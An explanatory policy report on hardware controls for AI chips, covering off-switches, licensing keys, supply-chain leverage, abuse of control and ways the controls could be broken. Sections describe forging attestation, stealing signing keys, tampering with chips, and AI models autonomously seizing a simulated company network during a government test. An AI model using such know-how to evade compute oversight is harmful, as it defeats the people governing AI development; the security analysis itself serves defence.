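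New capacity also takes time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. During that time, a state that left an agreement would depend largely on the chips and factories it already had. Scarcity gives the controller further leverage, since a buyer who loses access has few other suppliers. But scarcity also raises the rewards of smuggling, which is why CNAS (2026) recommends location verification and stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory.

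### How quickly old chips stop mattering

Suppose that every AI chip made from today has a working off-switch, that the world's total computing power doubles every year, and that no old chips wear out. Legacy chips, which lack the switch, will make up half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. But if the world started with 100 million H100-equivalents of legacy chips, all 100 million would still exist after three years, alongside 700 million with the switch.

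The stock has recently grown somewhat faster than that. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected the world's total to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to about 100 million by the end of 2027. Plan A would allow production to grow up to fourfold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects slower growth for AI data centres in Europe, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. That is about 1.6-fold a year in electrical power, and somewhat more in computing power because newer chips compute more per watt.

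| Yearly growth of the total | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2.25-fold | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 4-fold | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Whether the falling share is reassuring depends on what the old chips could still do. If the aim is to keep anyone from overtaking the supervised leaders, the share is the right measure. At the growth rate O'Gara and colleagues estimate, the computing power used in the largest training runs rises at least 64-fold in three years, so a fixed pool of old chips would soon fall far behind. The example also ignores the fact that chips wear out.

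If the aim is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model at all, the absolute amount of computing power matters. A pool of 100 million H100-equivalents is a thousand times what a frontier developer typically trains on now, and better algorithms will let its owners do more with it. Plan A would worsen this problem by making AI research public. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that a covert project could use about 38 per cent of the total progress made under full research transparency. It also notes that inspection gets harder as the total stock grows. To rule out a hidden pool of 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.5 per cent of a stock of 100 million, but more than 99.9 per cent of a stock of 800 million.

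Legacy chips are also replaced fastest when AI computing grows fastest, and some agreements are meant to prevent such rapid growth. If total computing stayed constant, each chip lasted exactly five years, and the chips' ages were evenly spread at the start, legacy chips would still make up 40 per cent of the total after three years.

Even the faster rates may be too slow in an emergency. If governments had only the year or so that Eli Lifland's estimate implies, and the total grew 2.25-fold in that year, legacy chips would still make up 44 per cent of it. Recovery through supply is better suited to slower losses, such as smuggling or a stolen key. It also works only while the controller keeps the factories. If an agreement between the United States and China collapsed, each would keep the factories on its own territory, and neither would have to accept new controls from the other.

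### Removing the factories

AI safety researcher David Krueger goes further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April 2026 blog post. He proposes getting rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, ideally through a verifiable international commitment. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to monitor the specialists who know how to build such chips, to make sure none of them started again in secret.

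Krueger argues that this is feasible because most of the supply chain is in the United States and allied countries. ASML's machines use lenses from the German company Zeiss, and most of the high-quality silicon comes from one mining district in North Carolina. TSMC's knowledge is spread across its workforce, so no single employee could take it elsewhere. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. A commenter asked whether he meant to close TSMC altogether, since phones and laptops need its chips too, and he does not specify in the post exactly which chip production would end.

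Dismantling the chip industry could make control last longer, because the race would not restart at once if an agreement collapsed. Governments would first have to rebuild the industry, and they could use the delay to negotiate again. But dismantling would also remove the leverage described in the supply argument, since a controller without factories could no longer offer new chips in return for compliance. A hidden stockpile would also be worth more if everyone else had given theirs up. Krueger himself warns that the plan becomes less effective every year, as chips accumulate, the technology spreads and models that anyone can download improve.

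The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website comes with a milder version as a fallback. If monitoring and anti-smuggling measures proved unworkable, states could ban the production of new AI chips and inspect factories only to confirm that they were making other kinds of chips. Monitored production is the first choice because AI chips have many harmless uses.

### The limits of design and supply

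Time is the most immediate obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started work in earnest now, in December 2026, controlled chips would replace older ones in frontier development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Every year of delay also adds to the stock of older chips. If that stock doubles yearly and the new design takes three years to reach the market, it will be eight times its present size when the first controlled chip ships.

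Two options are faster but easier to defeat. Engineers could add a guarantee processor to existing servers by replacing their network cards, or manufacturers could issue new firmware. In the meantime, governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors. It is also unclear who would pay for the better hardware. Petrie and colleagues expected demand from companies that want to protect their models and from US export rules, citing the security requirements of the since-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule as an example.

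Chinese chips are another limit on control, and they matter more for American controls than for a joint agreement. Plan A would bring Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, under the same inspections as Nvidia and TSMC. The United States acting alone can put an off-switch in Nvidia's chips but not in Huawei's, and foreign buyers who dislike the switch may prefer Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports export controls, has put Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of one Nvidia model. The group also says that China depends on the West for over 90 per cent of its AI computing power.

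These figures date from about 2025, and production may have risen since. Even at that level, a year's output is about twice as many chips as a frontier developer typically trains on, although a Huawei chip may be weaker than an H100. If output doubled every year, the first three years would produce 1.4 million chips. The legacy example assumes that all new chips carry controls, but with a producer outside the system, the uncontrolled pool keeps growing.

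People could eventually use ordinary computers to get around the controls. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. But if production of consumer devices roughly doubled, Plan A would have governments cap it through tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI drove an economic boom.

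On the slower of Petrie and Aarne's schedules, chips with built-in controls would only just have replaced older AI chips by then. Governments would have to start regulating the chips in phones and laptops almost as soon as they had finished with those in data centres.

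## The view that control may be too hard to undo

Measures that make hardware controls harder to break also make them harder to escape. If a government used these controls against its opponents, the opponents would face the same sealed enclosures, inspected factories and shortage of unlocked chips that were meant to stop smugglers.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the controls pass into abusive hands. If people have a 20 per cent chance each year of ending the abuse, it lasts five years on average, and the chance that the controls are in abusive hands fifty years from now is about 5 per cent. If durable hardware cuts the yearly chance of ending it to 0.5 per cent, the abuse lasts 200 years on average, and the fifty-year figure rises to about 35 per cent, even though the yearly chance of abuse beginning is unchanged.

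### Chips and uranium

One essay, by a specialist in AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that draconian measures to slow AI can themselves raise the risk of irrevocable catastrophe. It disputes the common view that humanity must choose between a large risk of disaster from AI and a delay that hardly matters in the long run, because the harm from slowing down depends on the method. Severe controls on a resource as important as the world's computing would give great power to whoever ran them. The essay warns that such a controller could create a permanent authoritarian society, perhaps one worse than extinction, and that the danger is greater while democracies are weakening. Its author thinks this risk probably exceeds the one the controls would prevent.

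Supporters of control often point out that governments already restrict uranium without becoming tyrannies. The essay replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can track the uranium and ignore how people use the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, since the same chips can serve a hospital, a newspaper or a dangerous research project, and a controller may have to look at the work itself to tell which. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and keep nearly everyone else's work private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The essay still accepts some export controls and customer checks, because it objects more strongly to more severe measures.

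This argument is strongest against rules about what people may do with AI, and weaker against rules about scale. Enforcing a limit on the size of training runs requires counting operations, which reveals little about what is being computed, and flexHEG chips could keep even the total private. Nobody has shown that they can do this at the necessary scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes private verification of total training compute as an open research problem. Each time better algorithms forced the parties to lower the limit, more ordinary users would come under inspection.

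Controllers may also find new uses for their powers. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* calls this function creep, citing police forces that adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Gomes adds that a government could use chip controls to hold back competitors of companies it favours. Under American export controls, a single government would hold these powers. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that users at home and abroad would fear that Washington could shut down their computing clusters on its own, and argued that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same.

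These fears concern proposals, not the export rules that the United States enforces today, which a later administration can repeal.

### What governments could read

In Plan A's inspected data centres, governments could read most of what people ask AI to do. The main protection would be zero data retention, a promise not to store users' questions or the model's answers. Companies already offer this. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their prompts and responses after processing them.

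*Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that Plan A would cap consumer use with full zero data retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The cap would be 100 million for a weaker, probabilistic version and 100 billion for use with no such promise. If the world filled all three quotas, about one-millionth of the computing power would have full zero data retention. The models allowed to run on it would also be comparatively weak.

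The critique's strongest point is that the United States and China could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal. Plan A has elaborate mechanisms to stop either country from abandoning the deal, but nothing comparable to stop them from abandoning zero data retention. If both did, each could still verify that the other was obeying the limits on AI, so neither would have a reason to retaliate. The people who lost their privacy would have no part in the negotiations.

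Safety work is already making such promises harder to keep. OpenAI notes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but its current safeguards for these customers examine each interaction separately. It is developing a system that would look across interactions without breaking the promise. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that use its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced a less strict arrangement in which companies could hold the data themselves.

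Defenders of Plan A answer that the US government can already obtain conversations from AI companies. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the government must currently give the company a reason, and must lie if it has no good one. If it had physical access to the data, it would not need to persuade anyone.

### The replies

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes the direct drawbacks of a rule from the indirect drawbacks of enforcing it. Banning cocaine deprives people of cocaine, but enforcing the ban also produced no-knock raids and drug cartels. Rules for legal medicines such as Xanax annoy doctors and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not created a police state, and a month's supply costs about $14. Alexander thinks chip rules would be even easier to impose, because large companies own the few chip factories. He suggests the rules would move the chip industry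 from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, though his own guess for the second figure was only the 75th.

Alexander also says the plan would not require licences for phones or laptops, or searches of private computers for existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. He accepts this as a real loss of freedom, although he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train anyway.

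The comparison with medicines rebuts the claim that inspecting factories leads to tyranny, but it is a weaker reply to the uranium argument. A pharmacy's records show which drug a patient bought, while an AI data centre may process the patient's letters, business plans and political opinions.

Another reply is that Plan A would spread power more widely than the present race does. It would ban open-weight models but require companies to publish their research, so that anyone with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. A co-author, answering the critique, argued that surveillance would be worse if countries raced instead, because fewer companies would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. The co-author added that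 the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private computing.

Alexander is less confident. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and in his experience foreign companies always comply when the United States does this. Having more companies would offer little protection if they all ran on chips that the same two governments could halt.

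Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguishes pause buttons that would stop computing for everyone, including whoever pressed them, from those that would let the holder cut off chosen opponents and keep computing. In comments published in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he credits Plan A with leaning towards the first kind. Such a button is poorly suited to everyday repression because using it also hurts its owner. Plan A's eventual software for halting chips would lose this advantage if it could stop one newspaper's computing and spare the government's.

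A commenter on the critique doubted that any design could solve the problem. The commenter argued that any plan giving governments enough power to manage AI could be changed slightly so that they do the same things but also keep the power for themselves, and that the governments carrying it out would prefer that version. Plan A without its privacy rules is one example. The reply was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator.

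Much of this dispute is about what would happen without the controls. Alexander expects an uncontrolled race to end with one company, or one company merged with its government, holding most of the power. Mowshowitz thinks that if humans refuse to steer AI, they will gradually hand decisions to AI systems and be unable to take them back. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in the same survey, thinks fast progress to superintelligence is unlikely and calls the plan's proposals "profoundly authoritarian" despite their good intentions. If Naam is right about the pace of progress, governments would risk entrenchment for very little benefit.

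The plan is meant to be reversible, but its final step might not be. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe a cautious decade that includes "keeping the whole thing reversible". At the end of that decade, according to *Introducing Plan A*, governments would give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, once researchers were very certain that the systems could be trusted. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy. An AI that reliably refused a dictator's orders would protect people from a coup, but a legitimate government might be unable to overrule it if researchers had misjudged its values.

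### What it would take to let go

Expiry dates can make control easier or harder to undo, depending on what expires. When a chip's licence expires, the chip stops working, so a controller can keep it off by doing nothing. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so the controller loses its mandate if they do nothing. Gomes recommends sunset clauses for chip controls, along with tamper-evident public logs of every licence and enforcement action, and seats for civil society groups that could challenge decisions before an independent body.

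However, a sunset clause would not unlock any chips. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the public key is part of the circuit, and the usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chips would still need licences after the law expired. A government could keep an office that approved every request automatically, but the next government could tell the office to start refusing requests.

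Publishing the private key would be more final, since owners could then sign their own licences. This might still not be enough, because some of the security blocks on each chip might rely on shared secrets instead. In Petrie's example of a million chips with a thousand blocks each, if a tenth of the blocks worked this way, the authority would have to publish 100 million secrets. If it had lost them, those blocks would stay locked. His proposal to give each batch of chips its own key could let the authority free the oldest chips first and watch what happened before freeing more, though it could not take back the keys it had already published.

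FlexHEG chips offer more options because their rules are software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish rules that bind all users equally from discretionary powers to restrict particular users' chips. Rules that bind everyone are much less useful for punishing opponents. They also consider requiring consensus or a supermajority for updates, and having baseline rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights. If chips returned to modest baseline rules whenever updates stopped, a controller could no longer shut them down by withholding an update. But anyone who wanted to escape newer, stricter rules would then have a reason to block updates.

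Splitting the keys among several parties is the most common safeguard, but it protects less against abuse than it first appears to. Gomes reports that Sastry and colleagues compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require several people to agree before a weapon can be used. Disagreement leaves the weapon unused, but with an off-switch that needs regular licences, it shuts the chips down.

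If a licence needs signatures from five of seven key-holders, any three can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needed only two signatures, stopping the chips would take six refusals, but any two holders could keep a forbidden project running. In general, if a licence needs *m* of *n* signatures, *n* − *m* + 1 refusals will block it. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to run chips without permission, but also easier to switch them off without good cause. To soften the consequences, Gomes would reduce the capabilities of a chip that missed a check-in instead of shutting it down at once.

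The controller would also have to give up its power over supply. If factories could make only locked chips, unlocking the old ones would bring a few years of freedom at most. Aarne and Petrie note that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the controls. The United States and China could therefore leave the system, at some cost, but a country that bought all its chips from them could not.

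Governments could agree in advance on the conditions for release. Buterin proposes agreed triggers for starting a pause, such as a severe pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and negotiators could write similar triggers for ending one. Mowshowitz likes the idea of triggers but asks who would honour them, since people have often ignored warning signs they once called obvious. Triggers for release have the further problem that the controller would usually judge whether the danger had passed.

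### The successor and the usurper

In a hypothetical country, a regulator licenses every large AI chip there, and the chips contain a limit on training that the regulator cannot change. The legislature fears that a president might one day refuse to leave office, so it creates a key that lifts both controls and entrusts it to the supreme court. A president then loses an election, stays on, and stops chip licences for newspapers and opposition parties. The court gives the key to the winner, who uses it to lift both controls.

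Suppose the president's soldiers reach the court first. The president secretly uses the release key to free the security services' chips from the training limit, and keeps everyone else's chips locked. The chips accept the order because they can check only that the right key signed it, not who won the election. Without the release key, the president could have denied opponents computing power but could not have escaped the limit.

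The legislature could split the key among the court, its own members and several foreign governments. The soldiers would then have to raid more places to get it, but a foreign government could withhold its part from a lawful winner whose policies it disliked. A mandatory three-month delay before any release took effect would give the public time to resist a usurper, but the usurper could use that time to find the opposition.

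The legislature could also make the release key lift only the regulator's power to refuse licences and leave the training limit in place. A thief would gain less from stealing the key, but an elected government that later judged the limit unnecessary could not remove it from existing chips. If the legislature created no release key, the soldiers would have no key to seize at the court, but the winner of the election would depend on licences from a regulator that the defeated president still controlled.

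## Whether the controls can be broken by remote attack or tampering

Soldiers could seize a release key held by a court, or a hacker might copy it remotely without anyone noticing. The owner of a controlled chip could also try to disable its controls without a key by tampering with it in a laboratory.

Most of the hardware controls that attackers would target do not exist yet. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software now in use, cannot switch chips off, so a hacker who broke into it could mislead Nvidia about the chips but could not shut them down or release them from control. The evidence on stronger controls is indirect. It comes from the security features of current processors, which researchers have repeatedly broken, and from tests of how well AI models can hack.

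### What an attacker could aim at

An attack can take away the controller's knowledge of the chips or its ability to stop them, and it can affect a single data centre or every chip in service.

| Target | What a successful attacker could do | What the controller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signs licences | Issue valid licences | The ability to stop any chip that accepts the key |
| Key that signs firmware | Rewrite or remove the rules | Potentially the whole fleet at once |
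| Servers that issue licences | License forbidden chips, or block everyone's licences | Its say over which chips run, until it regains the servers |
| Location records | Make missing chips appear to be in place | Knowledge |
| Data-centre management systems | Hide, alter or halt machines | Knowledge and control at one operator's sites |
| Private key inside one chip | Sign false reports as that chip | Knowledge of that chip, and perhaps of others |

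*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international "pause button" for AI, names forged licences as a key risk. A thief with a copy of the signing key could license chips for as long as the chips accepted that key. If a hacker controlled only the server, the forgery would end when the controller took the server back. Chips licensed in the meantime might have built up a large allowance, but in Petrie's embedded off-switch the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power.

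The firmware key could be even more useful to a thief, because in designs such as flexHEG the rules themselves are software. Owners normally choose when to install updates, which slows the spread of a malicious one. That protection would be lost if the flexHEG processor blocked its chip whenever three months passed without an update. A thief's update could then reach every chip within three months if nobody noticed it.

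Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could reroute the signals used to locate chips and that the tracking system would become a target. Rerouting is a weak objection to the timing method, since a detour only makes a chip look further away. The second objection is stronger because a hacker could alter the controller's records, and a stolen copy would show an enemy where a country's most important data centres are.

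Companies that sign software for millions of machines have lost control of their signing keys before. In 2022, hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to disguise malware as Nvidia software. Windows still accepted drivers signed with the certificates, though both had expired. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge logins and read US officials' email. Neither theft gave anyone control of AI chips. The Nvidia case is more relevant to them, because a chip with a public key built into its circuits would also keep accepting signatures made with the matching private key after it was stolen.

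### Freeing chips and hijacking the off-switch

A smuggler who attacks the controls wants chips to run without permission. A hostile government, or a criminal demanding a ransom, might instead want to stop chips that are running lawfully. A design that resists one of these attacks may be more vulnerable to the other.

In Petrie's dead man's switch, an attacker with a stolen licence key can keep chips running but not stop them. To stop them, the attacker has to prevent licences from arriving, for instance by disabling the servers that issue them. A 12-hour outage stops every chip if licences last 12 hours, but fewer than 2 per cent if licences last 30 days and chips renew them at different times. With 30-day licences, however, a smuggled chip could run for up to 30 days after the controller refused to renew its licence.

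Other designs are easier to use against the chips' owners. Ansari describes "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. An attacker could therefore disable chips by taking down the servers that verify their locations. Someone who stole a firmware key could remove the controls from some chips and disable others.

Splitting the keys makes it harder to free chips than to stop them, for hackers as well as officials. Under a five-of-seven rule, a hacker has to compromise five key-holders to free chips, but only has to disable three key-holders to stop the chips.

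The damage also depends on which kind of shutdown the hijacker triggers. Chips that stopped for lack of a licence would restart when licences resumed, but a flexHEG chip would never restart if its tamper response had blown its fuses. Designers could reduce the risk of a hijacker permanently disabling chips by letting only the enclosure's own sensors, not remote commands, trigger the fuses.

Under Plan A, a third party who stole one government's power to halt the chips could make it look as if that government had acted against the other, which could end the agreement.

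### What researchers have already broken

Many proposals for verifying what chips do build on confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work while a server processes it and produces signed evidence that the protection is on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer checks two signed reports, one from the AI chip and one from the server's main processor, which Intel makes. Nvidia's protection therefore depends partly on another company's chip.

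In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that observes the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel machines that still had trusted status, and could then forge evidence of protection on any processor. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI work unprotected while passing Nvidia's checks. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, weeks after two other disclosures.

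Existing processors will remain vulnerable. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption with an update. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD announced no plans to fix its affected processors, because it does not design their memory encryption to withstand physical attacks. This is reasonable for cloud customers, who usually trust the company that runs the data center, but under hardware control the company or state that runs it is the possible attacker.

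Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, using only software, although they had full control of the server, as an owner would. Each of these processors contains a secret root value, from which it derives a different signing key for each version of its firmware. A key stolen from an old, flawed version should therefore not let an attacker impersonate a newer one. Shen and Qin extracted the root value itself, so they could make an outdated processor appear fully updated. AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed.

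The result makes it less likely that a controller can always recover from an attack by issuing patches, because patches restore trust only if the controller can tell which chips have installed them.

Researchers have also found flaws in update checks and in AI chips. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures let them load unauthorised microcode, the processors' lowest-level instructions. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes software that corrupts an Nvidia chip's memory and then takes control of the host computer, though the paper demonstrates the complete attack on only one chip.

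Some of what a treaty would have to check has no protection against tampering. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers using several of Nvidia's B300 chips cannot yet get signed evidence about the software and routing tables that control the links between them. An inspector relying on the same evidence could not be sure which chips were working together. Outsiders also struggle to check the design, a problem that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) attributes to Nvidia's closed technology and lack of public specifications.

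Together, these results are a strong argument against using today's attestation to verify a treaty between rivals. They are weaker evidence about purpose-built controls, because manufacturers did not design today's attestation to resist a determined owner. For example, stealing an attestation key would not unlock a chip with Petrie's off-switch, because that key cannot sign licences.

### Why an owner is harder to stop than a hacker

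A remote hacker has to get into a system that someone else runs and may lose access as soon as the staff notice. The chip's owner can take it to a laboratory, disconnect it from the network, refuse updates, and experiment unobserved for months. If an attempt ruins the chip, the owner can try again on another.

Ansari sorts these opponents by their resources. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in software, and properly signed firmware could stop many of them. Well-funded private groups could infer a chip's secrets from its power use, or disturb its power supply to make a licence check fail. State laboratories could open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small security blocks have room for defences against the private groups' methods.

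The owner's main difficulty is the number of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that technicians at one laboratory bench can try to disable the controls on one chip a day, and that they ruin half the chips. At that rate, unlocking 100,000 chips, about as many as a frontier developer trains on, would take 100 benches five and a half years and use up 200,000 chips. Unlocking 750 would take 15 days. The opponent Petrie describes, who has a billion dollars and wants more than 10,000 working chips, could spend almost $100,000 on each.

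This reasoning is stronger for off-switches than for attestation. An owner has to unlock each chip separately, but a key extracted from one machine can sign false reports for any number of others. Controllers could limit the damage by accepting reports only from processors on an approved list and by watching for keys that appear too often. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services are already introducing such lists or checking that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre.

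Ansari thinks states are more dangerous as saboteurs of the supply chain. A state that altered a design or interfered with a factory could put the same hidden weakness into an entire production run. It would then have the same access to the hardware as an owner, and could reach the whole fleet as a hacker could.

### Hacking by AI

AI is making remote attacks easier. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI asked the models to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and had not planted a route for them to find (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.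 The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

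The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated security software, but nobody was on duty to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' protections for login details was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A configuration error let the models, which had no passwords, reach internal servers from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

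The configuration error makes the result less impressive, but it is also a warning to anyone who would run a licensing authority. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and that AISI's own review missed the error. The NCSC had also reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

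Zero Energy resembles the offices around a control system more than the system itself, so it is most relevant to location records, customer files and data-centre management networks, which run on ordinary computers. A signing key in a dedicated device that never releases it would be a harder target. But a hacker who took over the computers that send requests to the device might get it to sign anything without stealing the key.

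AI models are also getting better at attacking individual products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the most difficult category.

So far, criminals and spies have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's 2026 review, which covered 337 incidents and found that AI had not enabled any new class of attack. The review came out a month before the Zero Energy results, in which the models devised new techniques.

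Safeguards on commercial models offer only temporary protection. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy performance during 2027. On Petrie and Aarne's schedule, chips with built-in controls would not become dominant before about 2030, so the chips' designers have to plan for attackers with much better AI than today's.

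### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Ansari argues for tamper-evident chips on the grounds that tampering need not be impossible if inspectors are likely to discover it. The essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that this works only where owners let inspectors in. If rival states refuse each other access to their data centres, only tamper-proof chips would be enough.

Inspectors could check for tampering by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose a state has secretly altered 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random, and recognise every altered one they see, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state has altered only 0.1 per cent, they would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, but 100 altered chips would be far too few for a frontier training run.

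Inspectors may still find the evidence too late. If they came once a year, a state that altered its chips just after a visit could use them for almost a year before the next one. Eli Lifland estimates that the last stage of an unrestrained race might take no longer than that. Surprise visits would shorten the delay, but they would not help if a state defied the inspectors openly. The risk of open defiance is the best argument for a tamper-proof off-switch.

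The argument against waiting for more secure hardware is that it could take years. The essay adapts estimates that CNAS published in 2024 and suggests that tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037, given generous funding and chipmakers' cooperation. Tamper-evident devices added to existing servers could be in place between 2029 and 2033. Even these dates may be optimistic. An early flexHEG prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, but the essay found no active flexHEG projects and concluded that progress had stalled.

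Governments that want limits on training this decade will therefore have to accept tamper evidence, along with the inspections that make it useful.

### How defenders could respond

Defenders can avoid relying on any one barrier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the links between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 97 per cent.

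Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The checks that rely on people could begin with little preparation. All six checks detect violations but cannot stop a chip by themselves. Where the same hardware can enforce rules, the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would also make the hardware harder to hijack.

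Keeping a signing key offline in a vault would prevent most remote theft. This suits firmware keys, which an authority might use four times a year, but offline storage is much less practical for licence keys. Petrie's example of a million chips would require about 23,000 signatures a second, so a connected machine would have to sign the licences automatically. A simpler switch that needed one licence per chip every three months would require only about 11,000 signatures a day, which officials could approve in batches, but a stolen chip might then run for three months.

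A compromise would be to keep a master key offline and use it to authorise working keys that expire after a week. A thief who copied a working key could then use it for a week at most, if the chips had reliable clocks.

Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours. A licensing authority could do this on its own servers and use AI to look for mistakes before attackers find them, as AISI has done with its research platform. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, which favours a national authority over a small data centre. Patching chips is harder because other people own them. The authority could refuse licences to chips that had not installed an update, but an attack like Shen and Qin's would let owners fake the installation.

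Physical inspection makes up for some of these weaknesses because it does not depend on what the chips report. An inspector who counts 9,000 chips in a building that should contain 10,000 has found a problem, even if all 10,000 are still sending valid signatures.

### Tests that would settle the question

Governments could resolve much of this dispute by paying people to break a prototype. Baker and colleagues suggest tests by companies and intelligence agencies, or a contest run by the US standards institute, NIST. Someone would first have to fund a prototype good enough to be worth attacking.

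A useful contest would give each team the full design and a few dozen chips, since a serious attacker might have both. The organisers would record how much each team spent, how many chips it ruined, and how much cheaper its tenth success was than its first. They could base the pass mark for resisting smugglers on Petrie's billion-dollar opponent. The design would fail if a team found a repeatable way to unlock chips for less than about $100,000 each, or if breaking one chip revealed a way to unlock all the others.

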